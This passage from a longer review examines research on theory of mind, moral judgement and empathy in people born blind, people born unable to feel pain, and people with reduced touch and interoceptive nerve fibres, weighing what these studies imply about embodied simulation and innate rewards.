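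Outside the scanner, an experimenter read 20 short stories to 12 blind and 21 sighted children between four and twelve years old. The children answered 51 questions about what the characters wanted, knew and believed, and for 29 of these they had to explain a character's actions. The blind children got 70% right on average and the sighted children 80%. The difference was barely statistically significant, and was no longer significant when the researchers added either the youngest sighted child or the two oldest, who fell outside the age range.

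The groups did not differ reliably on the false-belief questions alone. They also did not differ on questions about what a character could learn by seeing, so children who have never seen do not appear to have a particular gap in their understanding of sight. On a questionnaire, parents of blind children rated their children's social understanding slightly lower than other parents did, but the difference could have been due to chance. With only 12 to 16 blind children, these comparisons could easily have missed a moderate difference.

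In the brain study, 17 blind and 114 sighted children aged 4 to 17 listened to 20-second stories. Some stories described a character's thoughts, wishes or feelings, some described people's appearance and relationships without mentioning their thoughts, and some involved only objects. In the sighted children, the theory-of-mind regions responded most to stories about thoughts, less to those about appearance and relationships, and least to those about objects.

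The blind children did not show this clear ordering when the researchers measured the average response in standard locations. The small number of blind children probably does not fully explain this, because 18 sighted children who wore blindfolds in the scanner did show the ordering. Activity in the different regions also rose and fell together less closely in the blind children than in the full sighted group, although not significantly less than in the blindfolded children. The regions for language showed no such difference.

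In a different analysis, Richardson and colleagues searched near the standard locations for the spots that responded most strongly to stories about thoughts in each child. In these spots, however, blind children's responses were about as specific to thoughts, compared with other facts about people, as those of sighted children. Searching for the most responsive spots makes any group's responses look more specific than they are, which weakens this evidence. But the similarity fits with a follow-up analysis suggesting that a smaller part of each region was specialised for thoughts in blind children than in sighted children.

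Differences in attention might explain some of the weaker responses. After each story, the children heard another sentence and judged whether it came next. Blind children answered correctly 75% of the time after stories about thoughts, compared with 88% for sighted children, and the gap was wider after stories about objects. Children who follow a story less closely will probably respond to it more weakly, however well they understand minds.

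The blind children's responses increased more with age than the sighted children's, as expected if they were catching up. Richardson and colleagues conclude that sight helps theory of mind develop but is not necessary for it. That seems right, and sight seems to help only modestly. Deaf children who get access to language late have more lasting difficulties, which suggests that conversation matters more than sight.

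### Judging right and wrong

There is much less evidence about blind people's morality. The belief that they have ordinary values rests mostly on everyday observation and only a little on measurement. Blind people keep friends, raise children and work as teachers and lawyers. If blindness from birth often made people indifferent to others, their families and colleagues would have noticed long ago. This is good evidence against a large effect, but everyday observation could easily miss a small one, and it is little help in judging whether blind children take longer to develop moral ideas.

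Markoulis's *Moral and cognitive reasoning features in congenitally blind children* (1988) did measure moral development. It compared blind children aged 6 to 12 with sighted children of similar age and social background, using the theory of the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget. Piaget asked children to judge characters in short stories. He thought young children judge an act mainly by the damage it causes and treat rules as fixed by adults, while older children give more weight to intentions and see rules as agreements that people can change.

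The blind children's moral reasoning developed more slowly overall, as did their general reasoning. But they kept pace with the sighted children in how they weighed retributive justice (punishment and what people deserve) against distributive justice (fair shares). In one of Piaget's stories about this conflict, children judge whether a mother may give the bigger piece of cake to her more obedient daughter. Younger children tend to approve because they think obedience deserves a reward, while older children are more likely to insist on equal shares.

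Markoulis also found that moral and general reasoning seemed to support each other in the sighted children, while in the blind children general reasoning seemed to influence moral reasoning more than the reverse. The blind children's moral delay may therefore have come from slower development of general reasoning, not from caring less about right and wrong. Their ideas about fairness may have kept pace because children encounter disputes over shares and punishments largely in conversation, but Markoulis did not test this explanation.

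This is a single study from 1988, and like other such interviews, it measured only moral judgement, not moral motivation. Richardson and colleagues' stories also included questions about lying and who deserved blame, but their main analysis combined these answers with those about thoughts and beliefs.

In *Blindness and social trust*, Ferrari, Vecchi and colleagues (2017) described two good or two bad things that a person had done and asked participants how trustworthy that person was. Adults who had gone blind early in life gave ratings similar to those of sighted adults but valued good behaviour more. When participants then heard about a third action that conflicted with the first two, the early-blind adults changed their minds more readily than the sighted adults. Perhaps people who cannot see a stranger's face learn to pay more attention to what the stranger does.

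Arioli, Ferrari and colleagues (2024), in *Direct reciprocity and reputation shape trust decisions similarly*, used an audio version of the Trust Game to test decisions with real consequences. In each round, participants received money and decided how much to invest in a partner, who had a good or bad reputation and behaved selfishly or cooperatively. Early-blind and sighted players made similar decisions. This suggests that both groups respond similarly to fair and unfair treatment, but not that they are equally generous, because investing in a trustworthy partner is also in a player's own interest.

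Blind people's memories of disgust also involve right and wrong. Galati and Cattaneo interviewed 60 adults (19 born blind, 21 with poor sight and 20 sighted) about four occasions in daily life when they had felt an emotion. The review *The role of visual experience in the production of emotional facial expressions* reports that sighted people mostly traced their disgust to things they had perceived, especially sights, while blind people mostly traced theirs to someone's bad behaviour, such as ignoring their disability or refusing to help.

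The memories show that people who have never seen a disgusted face can feel disgust at a moral wrong. They are not evidence that blind people have a stronger moral sense. Blind people encounter fewer disgusting sights, so moral disgust will make up a larger share of their memories of disgust even if they feel it no more often. Sighted people are also rarely refused help because of a disability.

### Feeling with others

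Galati and Cattaneo also asked about fear. The blind participants recalled only situations in which they themselves were in danger, while the sighted participants recalled as many involving danger to someone else as danger to themselves. This difference might suggest that the blind participants had less concern for others.

Blind people might care less about other people's safety, or they might learn of the danger too late to be afraid. A blind parent may not know that a toddler has wandered towards the road until a car brakes, whereas a sighted parent would see it happening. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by telling blind and sighted people about the same misfortune and comparing how they feel.

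For *Social Understanding beyond the Familiar*, Landmann, Krahmer and Böckler (2023) tested 29 visually impaired adults, of whom 14 were totally blind and 19 had been impaired from birth, and 27 sighted adults. Each participant heard 40 recordings in which actors told short personal stories. Some stories were neutral, about work or hobbies, and others involved something bad, such as illness or loss. In half of the recordings, the narrator was visually impaired. After each story, participants rated how they felt from −3 (very bad) to +3 (very good), then answered a question about the story.

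Across all participants, the average rating was 0.81 after neutral stories and −1.35 after bad ones. Visually impaired and sighted participants did not differ in how much the bad stories affected them. It also made no difference whether the narrator shared the listener's visual condition, and this held when Landmann and colleagues limited the visually impaired group to the 19 people impaired from birth. Hearing about a misfortune apparently affects blind people about as much as sighted people, so indifference is a less likely explanation of the fear memories.

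The result also limits what embodied simulation can explain. A blind listener cannot re-create the experience of driving a car, but can still feel bad for a driver who has had an accident. Across the whole sample, people did not respond more strongly to situations they found familiar, though sighted participants showed a slight tendency to do so. These findings are still consistent with a weaker version of the theory, in which the listener re-creates the narrator's distress but not the event that caused it.

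The visually impaired participants did slightly worse on the questions about the stories, with 73% correct against 78%. The gap appeared mainly for neutral stories by sighted narrators, and it was as large for questions about facts as for questions about thoughts. The visually impaired participants may have known less about the activities in those stories, many of which depended on sight.

Listeners could presumably hear distress in the actors' voices, and blind people may also pick up emotion through other senses. In *Enhanced Chemosensory Detection of Negative Emotions in Congenital Blindness*, Iversen, Ptito and colleagues (2015) compared 14 congenitally blind people with 14 sighted people and found that the blind participants were better at detecting negative emotions from body odour.

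Landmann and colleagues' rating measures affective empathy but cannot distinguish sympathy from personal distress. In *Empathy ability and emotion perception of people with visual disabilities*, Kim (2024) gave 30 visually disabled adults a questionnaire that separates the two. On a scale from 0 to 4, they averaged 3.3 for empathic concern, which is close to sympathy, and about 1.5 for personal distress, so they described themselves as caring and not easily overwhelmed.

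However, only ten of the 30 had lost their sight early, and Kim had no sighted comparison group. The participants also often failed to identify the emotion in recorded speech, but they heard the recordings over the phone, which may have made the task harder. Kim notes that research on empathy in visually disabled people is scarce.

None of these researchers observed whether blind people help others. People may describe themselves as more compassionate than they are, so a more direct test of moral motivation would be to watch whether young blind children try to comfort someone they can hear crying.

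## Born unable to feel pain: empathy for a pain never felt

A blind child who hears a playmate fall over and cry has probably fallen over too and knows how it feels, but a child with congenital insensitivity to pain has no such experience to draw on. Embodied simulation implies that such a child should find it hard to share other people's pain, having none to re-create. Pain is also an innate negative reward signal. If children come to care about suffering partly because their own suffering is bad for them, a child who never feels pain might grow up indifferent to other people's suffering.

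### Growing up without pain

Infants with the condition often bite off their fingertips or the tip of their tongue, according to GeneReviews, and older children and adults break bones and damage joints without noticing. Macmillan's *The Stuff of Superheroes*, an extract from a 2022 book by the neurologist Guy Leschziner, describes what this was like for one British family.

Paul was 34 when Leschziner interviewed him. His mother had noticed that he never cried as a baby. When he was about ten months old, his father accidentally stood on his arm, which lay hidden under soft toys, and Paul made no sound. Doctors later gave him electric shocks of up to 300 volts and saw no sign of pain.

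As a boy he tried to pull out his teeth with pliers, because his father had told him the tooth fairy paid a pound for each one. Once, when his parents refused him a snack before dinner, he broke his own fingers in front of them. He thinks he has had hundreds of fractures. He and his sister Vicky, who has the same condition, liked to hold their hands against the hot glass of a gas fire and listen to the skin sizzle. Their sister Amanda also had the condition and died of sepsis at thirteen months, partly because she showed none of the distress that would have warned her doctors.

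Paul even benefited from getting hurt, because doctors, nurses and family made a fuss of him. His father once found him on the garage roof and, on a neighbour's advice, told him he was welcome to jump, break both legs and spend two months in hospital. Paul jumped, broke both legs and loved being in hospital. This is a family anecdote, but it suggests that other people's attention was a powerful reward for him.

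Most children learn to keep away from hot pans by getting burned. Leschziner adds that a smack from a sister teaches a toddler to respect her toys. Parents of a child who feels no pain have to teach these lessons some other way, and there is little research on how they do it. Riečanský and Lamm suggest that people with the condition learn by association which things are painful for others. Paul learned this way in a restaurant when he dared a friend to eat a very hot chilli. After one bite the friend was sweating and his mouth was burning. Paul ate five chillies and felt heat but no discomfort.

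Paul thinks this kind of learning has left a gap in his empathy. "I have a hard time showing empathy to someone who is in pain," he told Leschziner, because it is difficult to understand a pain you don't feel. His father compared it to teaching a blind man about colours. But Paul said he knew grief well, having lost several relatives, so his difficulty seems specific to physical pain. It is unclear from his remark whether he doesn't realise how badly someone is hurting, or realises it but feels little in response.

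### The SCN9A form

Paul's condition comes from mutations in SCN9A, one of the two genes most often involved in insensitivity to pain. The gene carries the instructions for a sodium channel called Nav1.7, a pore in the membrane of nerve cells. A small change in voltage opens the pore and lets charged sodium into the cell. The sodium changes the voltage nearby, which opens the next pore, and so a signal travels along the nerve.

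The nerve cells that carry pain signals depend heavily on the sodium channel Nav1.7. Paul has no working Nav1.7, so a burn or fracture never sends a pain signal to his brain. Nerve cells that rely on other sodium channels still work, so he can feel touch and warmth. His parents each carry one faulty copy of the gene and feel pain normally. Each of their three children had a one-in-four chance of inheriting both faulty copies, and all three did.

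The SCN9A form is useful for studying empathy because intellect is typically normal and the fault lies mainly in the nerves that signal injury. Pain has a sensory side, including its location and strength, and an emotional side, its unpleasantness. Some people with damage to the anterior cingulate cortex can locate a pain and judge its strength but are not bothered by it. Paul feels grief, so the brain systems that make experiences unpleasant probably work in him, but pain signals never reach them.

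This form takes away pain and smell, and may also take away some of the pleasure of gentle touch. In *Nav1.7 is required for normal C-low threshold mechanoreceptor function*, three people with SCN9A mutations did not find slow stroking of the forearm more pleasant than fast stroking, but eight other people did.

### Judging other people's pain

The neurologist Nicolas Danziger, who works at a pain clinic in Paris, led the two main studies of empathy in people with the condition. The first, *Is pain the price of empathy?* (Danziger, Prkachin and Willer, 2006), compared 12 patients with a large group of people who could feel pain. The Neurocritic's *Misery and Empathy* (2006) describes the patients as having an inherited disorder of the thin nerve fibres, so they may not all have had Paul's mutation. The researchers first confirmed that the patients felt no discomfort anywhere on the limbs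 or face from long pinpricks, strong pressure or temperatures of 0 and 50°C.

One task was a questionnaire about imaginary events, such as a mosquito bite or having a tooth drilled without a painkiller. Participants rated from 1 to 10 how painful each would be for themselves and for someone else. The patients' ratings of other people's pain did not differ from the control group's. They evidently knew, at least in words, which events hurt and how much.

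In another task, participants judged pain from facial expressions, and the patients again did about as well as the controls. If people read expressions through embodied simulation, a grimace of pain should be hard to read for someone who has never had a reason to make one. But the patients have seen many such grimaces, and they may have learned what the expression means as they learned about dentists.

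Patients rated the injuries in video clips of accidents as less painful on average than controls did, and found the clips less upsetting. Their ratings also varied more from person to person. The clips came from a website of amusing mishaps and showed, for example, a skateboarder landing on his back, a boxer badly twisting an ankle and a gymnast falling from a bar. Viewers could not see the victims' faces or hear them cry out.

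Ignorance of what hurts is unlikely to be the whole explanation, given the patients' answers to the questionnaire. But most people have heard that having a tooth drilled without a painkiller is agony, while few have heard how much it hurts to miss a diving board. Someone who has twisted an ankle can use that memory to judge the boxer's injury, whereas a patient has to judge it from how the accident looks. The patients' lower estimates of pain could then explain their milder emotional reactions.

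The last measure was the Balanced Emotional Empathy Scale, a questionnaire about how strongly people tend to share others' feelings. Patients scored about the same as controls. Patients with higher scores attributed more pain to other people, both when judging faces and when watching accidents, but there was no such relationship among controls.

Danziger, Prkachin and Willer conclude that people can perceive pain in others and empathize with them without ever having felt pain themselves. But they think someone who cannot feel pain will often underestimate other people's pain when there are no emotional cues, unless they are unusually empathetic. An empathetic patient might think harder about what a victim is going through, or might have paid more attention over the years to how injured people react.

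Part of this contrast could be a statistical artifact. Controls varied less in their ratings of the accidents, and low variation tends to weaken correlations. A correlation based on 12 people is also imprecise. The similar empathy scores are reassuring, but they are based on how the patients described themselves.

Paul's remark fits these results fairly well. They suggest that someone like him would find it harder to empathize with an injured person who stays quiet than with one who screams.

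### Brain responses to other people's injuries

The second study, *Can We Share a Pain We Never Felt?* (Danziger, Faillenot and Peyron, 2009), used brain scans to test whether patients respond to other people's pain in the same brain regions as everyone else. It focused mainly on the anterior insula and mid-cingulate cortex. These regions respond to both felt and observed pain, which many researchers had taken as a sign that observers simulate the pain they see.

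ShockMD's *The Neurobiology of Empathy through Pain Research* (2009) reprints the researchers' account of their method. They scanned 13 patients and 13 controls in two experiments. In one, participants saw body parts in painful situations, such as a finger caught in shears. In the other, they saw faces expressing pain. In both experiments, they had to imagine how the person felt. The researchers expected weaker activity in the patients' anterior insula and mid-cingulate cortex. They also thought patients might rely more on regions near the midline of the brain, which are active when people take someone else's emotional perspective.

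The first prediction failed, as both regions responded similarly in patients and controls. "We were expecting a huge difference between the two groups," Danziger says in the Science News article *I feel your pain, even though I can't feel mine*. The second prediction was better supported. Patients with higher empathy scores had more activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex when they saw body parts, and in the posterior cingulate cortex when they saw faces. Among controls, midline activity was only weakly related to empathy scores.

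Riečanský and Lamm report a study by Salomons and colleagues in which people with the condition received stimuli that would hurt anyone else. They felt no pain, yet the brain regions usually associated with pain responded normally. If these regions can respond when a person feels no pain, their response to someone else's injury is poor evidence that the patients were simulating that person's pain. Danziger's team suggested that this response reflected the unpleasant emotional meaning of what participants saw.

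By the same reasoning, the scans cannot show that patients cared as much as controls did. *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain* (Jarrett, 2009) reports that controls with more activity in the insula and mid-cingulate cortex also showed more physical arousal, but patients showed no such link. Perhaps controls reacted more with their bodies and patients had to rely more on imagination. Danziger told Science News that the patients' empathy is "far from automatic".

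The midline regions take part in many kinds of thinking, however, so activity there does not prove that the patients were making a special effort to imagine the pain. The team also could not measure the amygdala, a region important for emotion, because nearby bone interferes with the signal. Danziger thought that simulation of pain might still occur in the amygdala.

### What painkillers do to empathy

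If people who feel pain draw on it when they empathise, dulling their pain should also dull their empathy. Markus Rütgen, Claus Lamm and colleagues in Vienna have tested this by giving volunteers an inert pill and telling them it was a strong painkiller. Volunteers who believed this rated electric shocks to their own hand as less painful, and another person's shocks as less painful and less unpleasant to witness. The effect largely disappeared when volunteers took naltrexone, a drug that blocks the body's own opioids, which suggests that these opioids help regulate both pain and empathy.

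But the effect on empathy does not always appear. Hartmann, Forbes and colleagues (2022), in *Placebo Analgesia Reduces Costly Prosocial Helping to Lower Another Person’s Pain*, gave the fake painkiller to 45 adults and compared them with 45 who took nothing. The pill reduced the participants' own pain as expected, but it did not reliably change how painful they thought another person's shocks were or how unpleasant they found watching them.

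The same experiment included a rare test of whether people act to relieve someone's pain. In each round, an actor posing as another participant was supposedly due to receive six shocks. The real participant could either rest or squeeze a handgrip hard to spare the actor one to five of them. The fake painkiller made people less willing to help only when the effort would spare a single shock. When it would spare five, both groups helped about equally often. When people given the fake painkiller did help, they squeezed very slightly less hard.

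Across both groups, participants who found the other person's pain more unpleasant to watch helped somewhat more often, though the correlation was weak (0.22). Their ratings of how painful it was made no difference to how often they helped. This suggests that judging other people's pain accurately is not enough to make someone help, so the patients' good scores on the verbal questionnaire are limited evidence of moral motivation.

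Another possible problem with the placebo studies is that people who have taken a "painkiller" may expect to feel less of everything, or may assume without thinking that other people's shocks are mild too. Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm (2026), in *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain*, tried to avoid this by giving 35 people naltrexone in one session and an inert pill in another, and telling them that both pills improved the quality of brain scans.

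Because naltrexone blocks the body's natural pain relief, the researchers predicted that it would worsen participants' own pain and increase their empathy. Instead, participants on naltrexone rated their own shocks as less painful and found the other person's shocks less unpleasant to watch. Their estimates of the other person's pain did not reliably change.

Felt pain and affective empathy both changed in the unexpected direction, which is some evidence that they are connected. Braunstein and colleagues argue that a general numbing would also have lowered participants' estimates of the other person's pain. This argument is unconvincing, because someone whose emotions are slightly dulled can still see that a shock hurts. The effects were also small, and naltrexone did not change how long participants could keep a hand in cold water.

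Braunstein and colleagues acknowledge that the placebo studies of empathy all come from their own laboratory and nobody else has replicated them, although other researchers have reported a similar effect with paracetamol. The experiments make it plausible that people's own pain system influences how bad they feel for others, but they are much weaker evidence that it influences how well people understand others' pain.

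### Separate brain patterns for felt and observed pain

Other brain research suggests that felt and observed pain are quite different. A brain region may be active in both cases but do different things in each. *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns* (Krishnan, Woo and colleagues, 2016) therefore examined detailed patterns of activity across the whole brain.

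Twenty-eight people took part in a scanning study. In some trials, they felt painful heat of 46, 47 or 48°C on the forearm or foot. In others, they looked at pictures of injured hands and feet and imagined the injuries were happening to them. After each trial, they rated the intensity of the pain.

The researchers used a brain pattern from earlier work that tracked felt pain. It distinguished the strongest heat from the weakest in every participant, but could not distinguish severe from mild injuries in the pictures. They then trained a computer to find a new pattern that tracked observed pain, which distinguished severe from mild injuries in every participant but did no better than chance with heat. The pattern for observed pain relied partly on the temporoparietal junction and the medial prefrontal cortex, where both blind and sighted adults process stories about beliefs.

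The participants were trying to imagine the injuries in their own bodies, and still did not produce the pattern for felt pain. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that observers literally re-create the pain they see, but less so with the idea that they share some of its unpleasantness. Pictures of strangers' hands may also arouse less feeling than seeing a person receive shocks in the same laboratory, and a pattern chosen because it predicts one experience well may leave out activity common to both felt and observed pain.

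### Can both findings be true?

The patients show that people can empathise with pain they have never felt, while the drug studies suggest that people who do feel pain draw on their own experience of it to empathise. Both findings can be true if feeling pain contributes to empathy but is not necessary for it. The results from the accident clips fit this explanation, since patients did as well as other people when they had words or a face to go on and fell behind only when a clip showed the injury alone. Similarly, people born without arms recognised ordinary arm movements easily but had more trouble with moving dots.

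The two kinds of study also differ in where pain is disrupted. In the patients, the nerves fail to deliver pain signals to the brain. A fake painkiller doesn't affect the nerves in the hand. It works through the brain's own opioids, which naltrexone blocks. If the brain uses a common system to make many experiences unpleasant, the drugs could weaken empathy by acting on that system. The patients would still have that system, because other kinds of suffering engage it.

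Several findings fit this explanation. *Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary* describes a growing suspicion that the brain activity shared by felt and observed pain represents something general, such as arousal or negative feeling. Researchers in Vienna replaced the pill with a gel that supposedly numbed one part of the body, but this did not reduce empathy. One such study, *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others’ Pain* (Hartmann, Riva and colleagues, 2021), found no reduction specific to the bodily sensation of pain. The gel should have reduced empathy if people re-created another person's injury in the matching part of their own body.

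Giving naltrexone to people with insensitivity to pain could test this explanation. If they too became less distressed when they saw someone in pain, the effect could not depend on feeling pain from the shocks or remembering past pain. The effect was small in Braunstein and colleagues' study of 35 participants, and the condition is so rare that recruiting enough people for such a trial would be difficult.

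### Grief without pain

People with the condition have suffered in other ways. *Clinical features for diagnosis and management of patients with PRDM12 congenital insensitivity* reports that people with three genetic forms, including SCN9A, feel emotional pain. Paul talks every week with Steven, an American who has the same condition. Steven's brother, who had it too, killed himself after repeated spinal fractures, which he could not feel, slowly took away the use of his legs and left him unable to hunt or fish.

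The brain may turn grief into physical pain without signals from the nerves that detect injury. *Tension-type headache as the unique pain experience of a patient* describes a 32-year-old woman who had broken bones and severely burned herself as a child without feeling pain. Three weeks after her younger brother died in a car accident, she had an intense headache, the only pain of her life. This is a single case, but it suggests that the brain can produce pain in someone who has never felt it.

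Jarrett notes that grief and social exclusion also activate the insula and mid-cingulate cortex, and that the patients in the scanner might have drawn on their experience of these feelings to empathise with physical pain. A patient who has been frightened or bereaved knows what it is like to want something to stop. That may be enough to understand why an injured person needs help, even if the injury means little to the patient.

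The studies are therefore good evidence that people can empathize with physical pain without having felt it. They cannot show whether someone who had never suffered at all would care about other people's suffering, because people with insensitivity to pain still suffer in other ways. They also grow up with most of the ordinary pleasures of company, as Paul's enthusiasm for hospital suggests.

### Moral judgement

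There appears to be no published study of moral judgement in people born unable to feel pain, and neither of Danziger's studies measured whether patients help others. The stories in any future test of moral judgement would need to state how much the victim suffered. Otherwise, a patient who thinks a fall hardly hurts may judge the man who caused it too leniently because of a mistake about pain rather than a lack of concern.

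The closest evidence comes from people who can feel pain. Xiao, Zhu and Luo (2015), in *Experiencing Physical Pain Leads to More Sympathetic Moral Judgments*, asked Chinese students to hold a hand in either icy or warm water. The students then read about Heinz, who cannot afford a drug that might save his dying wife and steals it, and rated from 1 to 5 how moral the theft was. Those who had just been in pain judged Heinz more favourably and scored higher on a questionnaire about their own empathy. A second experiment with 120 students gave the same result.

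Xiao and colleagues think this supports the view that moral judgement depends partly on bodily experience. But the effect did not differ reliably between students who read that the wife's illness was painful and those who read that it was fatal but painless. If being in pain had helped the students understand the wife's pain, the effect should have been larger when her illness was painful. The ice water may instead have made them more sympathetic to anyone in trouble.

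Approving of the theft is also not obviously a better moral judgement than condemning it, since the druggist has a claim too. A brief change in students who had felt pain all their lives is weak evidence about what values a person born unable to feel it would develop.

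## Fewer nerve fibres for gentle touch and for the body's internal state

If concern for others grows out of innate rewards, the pleasure of being stroked is an obvious candidate. A few inherited disorders leave people with fewer of the nerve fibres that probably carry the signals for this pleasure. One of these disorders also cuts off much of the information the brain receives about the inside of the body.

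### C-tactile fibres

The skin has both fast and slow nerve fibres for touch. The fast fibres have an insulating sheath and carry signals about where something is touching the skin and what it feels like. The slow ones, called C-tactile fibres, have no sheath and carry signals about 50 times more slowly. They are present in hairy skin, such as on the forearm, but nobody has clearly shown that they work in the palm. They respond most strongly to a light stroke at skin temperature, moving at 1 to 10 centimetres per second, much like a caress.

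McGlone (2026), in *C-low threshold mechanoreceptors*, recounts that the Swedish physiologist Yngve Zotterman found fibres of this kind in a cat and thought they might produce tickling. Scientists later presumed that humans had lost them during evolution, but in 1990 Magnus Nordin found them in people by pushing a fine tungsten electrode through the skin into a nerve above the eye and recording from single fibres.

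The main evidence that these fibres make touch pleasant comes from brushing experiments. People tend to like strokes of about 3 centimetres per second best, and find slower and faster ones less pleasant. C-tactile fibres also fire most at about that speed, whereas the fast fibres fire more as the brush speeds up.

Olausson and colleagues studied people who had lost their fast touch fibres but kept the C-tactile ones. These people could still feel light touch on the forearm, though not on the palm. Stroking activated their posterior insula, which receives signals about the state of the body, but not the brain regions that normally handle touch. The pleasure they get from stroking may be faint. Macefield, Norcliffe-Kaufmann and colleagues (2014) note in *Disturbances in affective touch in hereditary sensory & autonomic neuropathy type III* that such people can report it only when researchers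 make them choose between set answers.

### Touch in a Swedish family

Members of a large family in northern Sweden have the opposite loss because they carry a mutation in the gene for nerve growth factor (NGF), a protein that keeps certain young nerve cells alive. Yasuhiro Indo explains in *NGF-dependent neurons and neurobiology of emotions and feelings* that an embryo produces more nerve cells than it needs. The tissues these cells grow into release a limited amount of NGF, and cells that don't get enough die. Carriers with one faulty copy of the gene make less usable NGF, so they have fewer thin fibres, probably including C-tactile ones, but their fast touch fibres are intact.

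Morrison and colleagues (2011), in *Reduced C-afferent fibre density affects perceived pleasantness and empathy for touch*, stroked the arms of ten carriers at different speeds. The carriers found slow, gentle strokes less pleasant than matched controls did. Their ratings changed with speed roughly in a straight line instead of following the usual upside-down U. In the scanner, their posterior insula did not respond differently to strokes at the speeds that activate C-tactile fibres most strongly than to strokes at other speeds.

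The carriers also rated touch that they saw other people receive, and these ratings closely resembled their ratings of touch on their own skin. Morrison and colleagues conclude that people judge the touch others receive by their own experience of touch, whether or not that experience is typical.

This supports embodied simulation better than the studies of people who cannot feel pain, because those people could learn from others which events hurt. Hardly anyone discusses how fast a caress should be, so a carrier has little to go on except personal experience. But a carrier could also ask "Would I like that?" and answer from memory, without re-creating the touch in any bodily sense. The resulting mistake is also small and concerns only cognitive empathy, since a person who underestimates how much a friend enjoys having their arm stroked may still care a good deal about the friend.

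### How much pleasure is left?

Macefield and colleagues tested 15 people with familial dysautonomia, another inherited disorder that greatly reduces the number of thin fibres in the skin. They brushed the participants' forearms and legs at five speeds, from 0.3 to 30 centimetres per second. As in the Swedish carriers, the upside-down U was missing. On the forearm, eight participants found the slowest strokes unpleasant and the faster ones pleasant, and the other seven found every speed about equally pleasant.

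Macefield and colleagues suggest that these seven were responding to something other than speed, such as the softness of the brush. On average, the whole group rated forearm brushing as highly as controls did. The disorder therefore seems to remove the preference for caressing speeds without always removing the pleasure of touch. In *Nav1.7 is required for normal C-low threshold mechanoreceptor function*, six people with the SCN9A form of pain insensitivity rated fast strokes about as highly as other people did, so this form also seems to leave the pleasure of fast strokes intact.

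One person's ratings are hard to interpret because, as *To touch or to be touched* points out, healthy people also vary widely in which speeds they like. The fast fibres probably contribute to the pleasure too. *Aβ-CT Affective Touch* (Case, Madian and colleagues, 2023) discusses cancer patients whose surgeons had cut the spinal pathway that supposedly carries all signals from C fibres. The operation impaired the patients' sense of pain, temperature and itch, but they found gentle touch as pleasant as before. Case and colleagues also found that the pleasantness of both stroking and deep pressure depends on fast fibres. A child with few C-tactile fibres might therefore enjoy a firm hug as much as any other child.

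### Feeling pain without the urge to escape

Later studies of the Swedish family focused on pain. The carriers recognise painful heat at about the same temperature as other people but report a weaker and slower urge to escape it. Perini, Ceko and colleagues (2020), in *Mutation Carriers with Reduced C-Afferent Density Reveal Cortical Dynamics of Pain-Action Relationship*, applied painful or harmless heat and told participants either to press a button or not to press it. The carriers made more mistakes than controls. During the task, they also had more activity in the brain's primary regions for sensation and movement, but not in the anterior insula or mid-cingulate cortex, which seem to help turn pain into action.

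This distinction between noticing pain and wanting it to stop matters for theories of innate reward, which hold that a signal shapes what a child comes to value by motivating the child to seek or avoid something. The carriers still receive information about heat, but it motivates them less. Perhaps they also notice a caress as readily as anyone but seek it out less often. The brushing experiments measured only how pleasant the touch felt.

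Carriers also differ in the wiring of their brains. *White matter differences in motor and affective-motivational networks of pain-indifferent carriers* (Tamasauskas, Perini and colleagues, 2026) used brain scans to compare 11 carriers with 11 controls. The carriers had less dense fibres in the brainstem, mostly in pathways for movement, and fewer connections to the left anterior cingulate cortex. The researchers had instead expected to find thinner pathways carrying pain signals up from the body.

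Tamasauskas and colleagues think a lifelong shortage of incoming signals may have altered how the brain developed. The mutation could also have affected the brain more directly, and the 22 scans cannot show which explanation is right. Either way, researchers cannot treat the carriers as people with ordinary brains who merely receive weaker signals.

The carriers' general development seems unremarkable. Tamasauskas and colleagues report that they had normal cognitive abilities and 12 years of schooling, like the controls. Some had broken bones without feeling pain. If having fewer C-tactile fibres seriously disrupted social development, doctors who have followed this family for years would probably have noticed. But the studies measured ratings, reactions to heat and brain structure, so they could easily have missed a slightly weaker attachment to parents or less interest in company.

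### Losing signals from inside the body

The NTRK1 form of pain insensitivity involves a much greater loss. The NTRK1 gene encodes TrkA, the receptor that nerve cells use to detect NGF. Without a working receptor, cells that need NGF die during development even when NGF is plentiful. The condition affects about one person in 600,000 to 950,000 in Japan, according to *Novel deep intronic variants in NTRK1 underlying congenital insensitivity to pain*, and is probably rarer elsewhere.

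The thin fibres that these patients lack carry signals from tissues throughout the body about injury, temperature, chemical changes and the state of the internal organs. This sense of the body's own condition is called interoception. The patients also lack the sympathetic nerve cells that carry signals in the other direction, to sweat glands, blood vessels and the muscles that raise hairs. They do not sweat, even on their palms when they are nervous, so they overheat easily. They also do not get goose bumps, and holding an arm in ice water does not raise their blood pressure.

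Indo, a paediatrician at Kumamoto University Hospital, first proposed in *Nerve growth factor, interoception, and sympathetic neuron* that these losses affect emotion. He built on the neurologist Antonio Damasio's "somatic marker" hypothesis, which holds that an emotion changes the state of the body, the brain registers the change, and the resulting "gut feeling" helps a person decide what to do. For example, someone about to cheat a friend might feel their stomach tighten and think again. People with the NTRK1 form lack both nerves that carry signals from the brain to the body and nerves that carry signals back, so Indo saw them as a natural test of the hypothesis. In the later paper, Indo went further and argued that NGF-dependent nerve cells are probably necessary for human emotions and feelings.

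People with the condition do feel emotional pain, according to *Clinical features for diagnosis and management of patients with PRDM12 congenital insensitivity*, and Indo himself describes their tantrums. Both are evidence against the proposal, which implies that they should have little emotional life. Both are consistent with a weaker version, in which signals from the body help to regulate emotion or guide decisions.

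The loop is also only partly cut. Indo acknowledges that it is unclear whether the vagus nerve, a major route from the internal organs to the brain, depends on NGF. Hormones and other chemicals in the blood can reach some parts of the brain directly. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain (HSNA type IV)* (Millichap, 2015) summarises a study of 14 patients who had almost no noradrenaline in their blood, as expected in people without sympathetic nerve endings. Their adrenaline, which comes mainly from the adrenal glands, was normal and rose when they stood up. Indo thought these patients probably have no "fight-or-flight" reaction, but they may still have the part carried by the blood.

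### Why the behaviour problems are hard to interpret

Clinical reports appear to give the proposal some support. Indo, drawing partly on reports from the 1960s, describes affected children as hyperactive, erratic and easily frustrated. In Indo's account, they have tantrums when they do not get what they want and avoid other people's attempts to form relationships with them. A Chinese team with data on about 50 patients also reports that many children have developmental delays and severe attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. The team describes one patient in *Autism spectrum disorder in a boy with congenital insensitivity to pain*. This single case is weak evidence of a link with autism, because autism is common enough for a group of 50 to include one case by chance.

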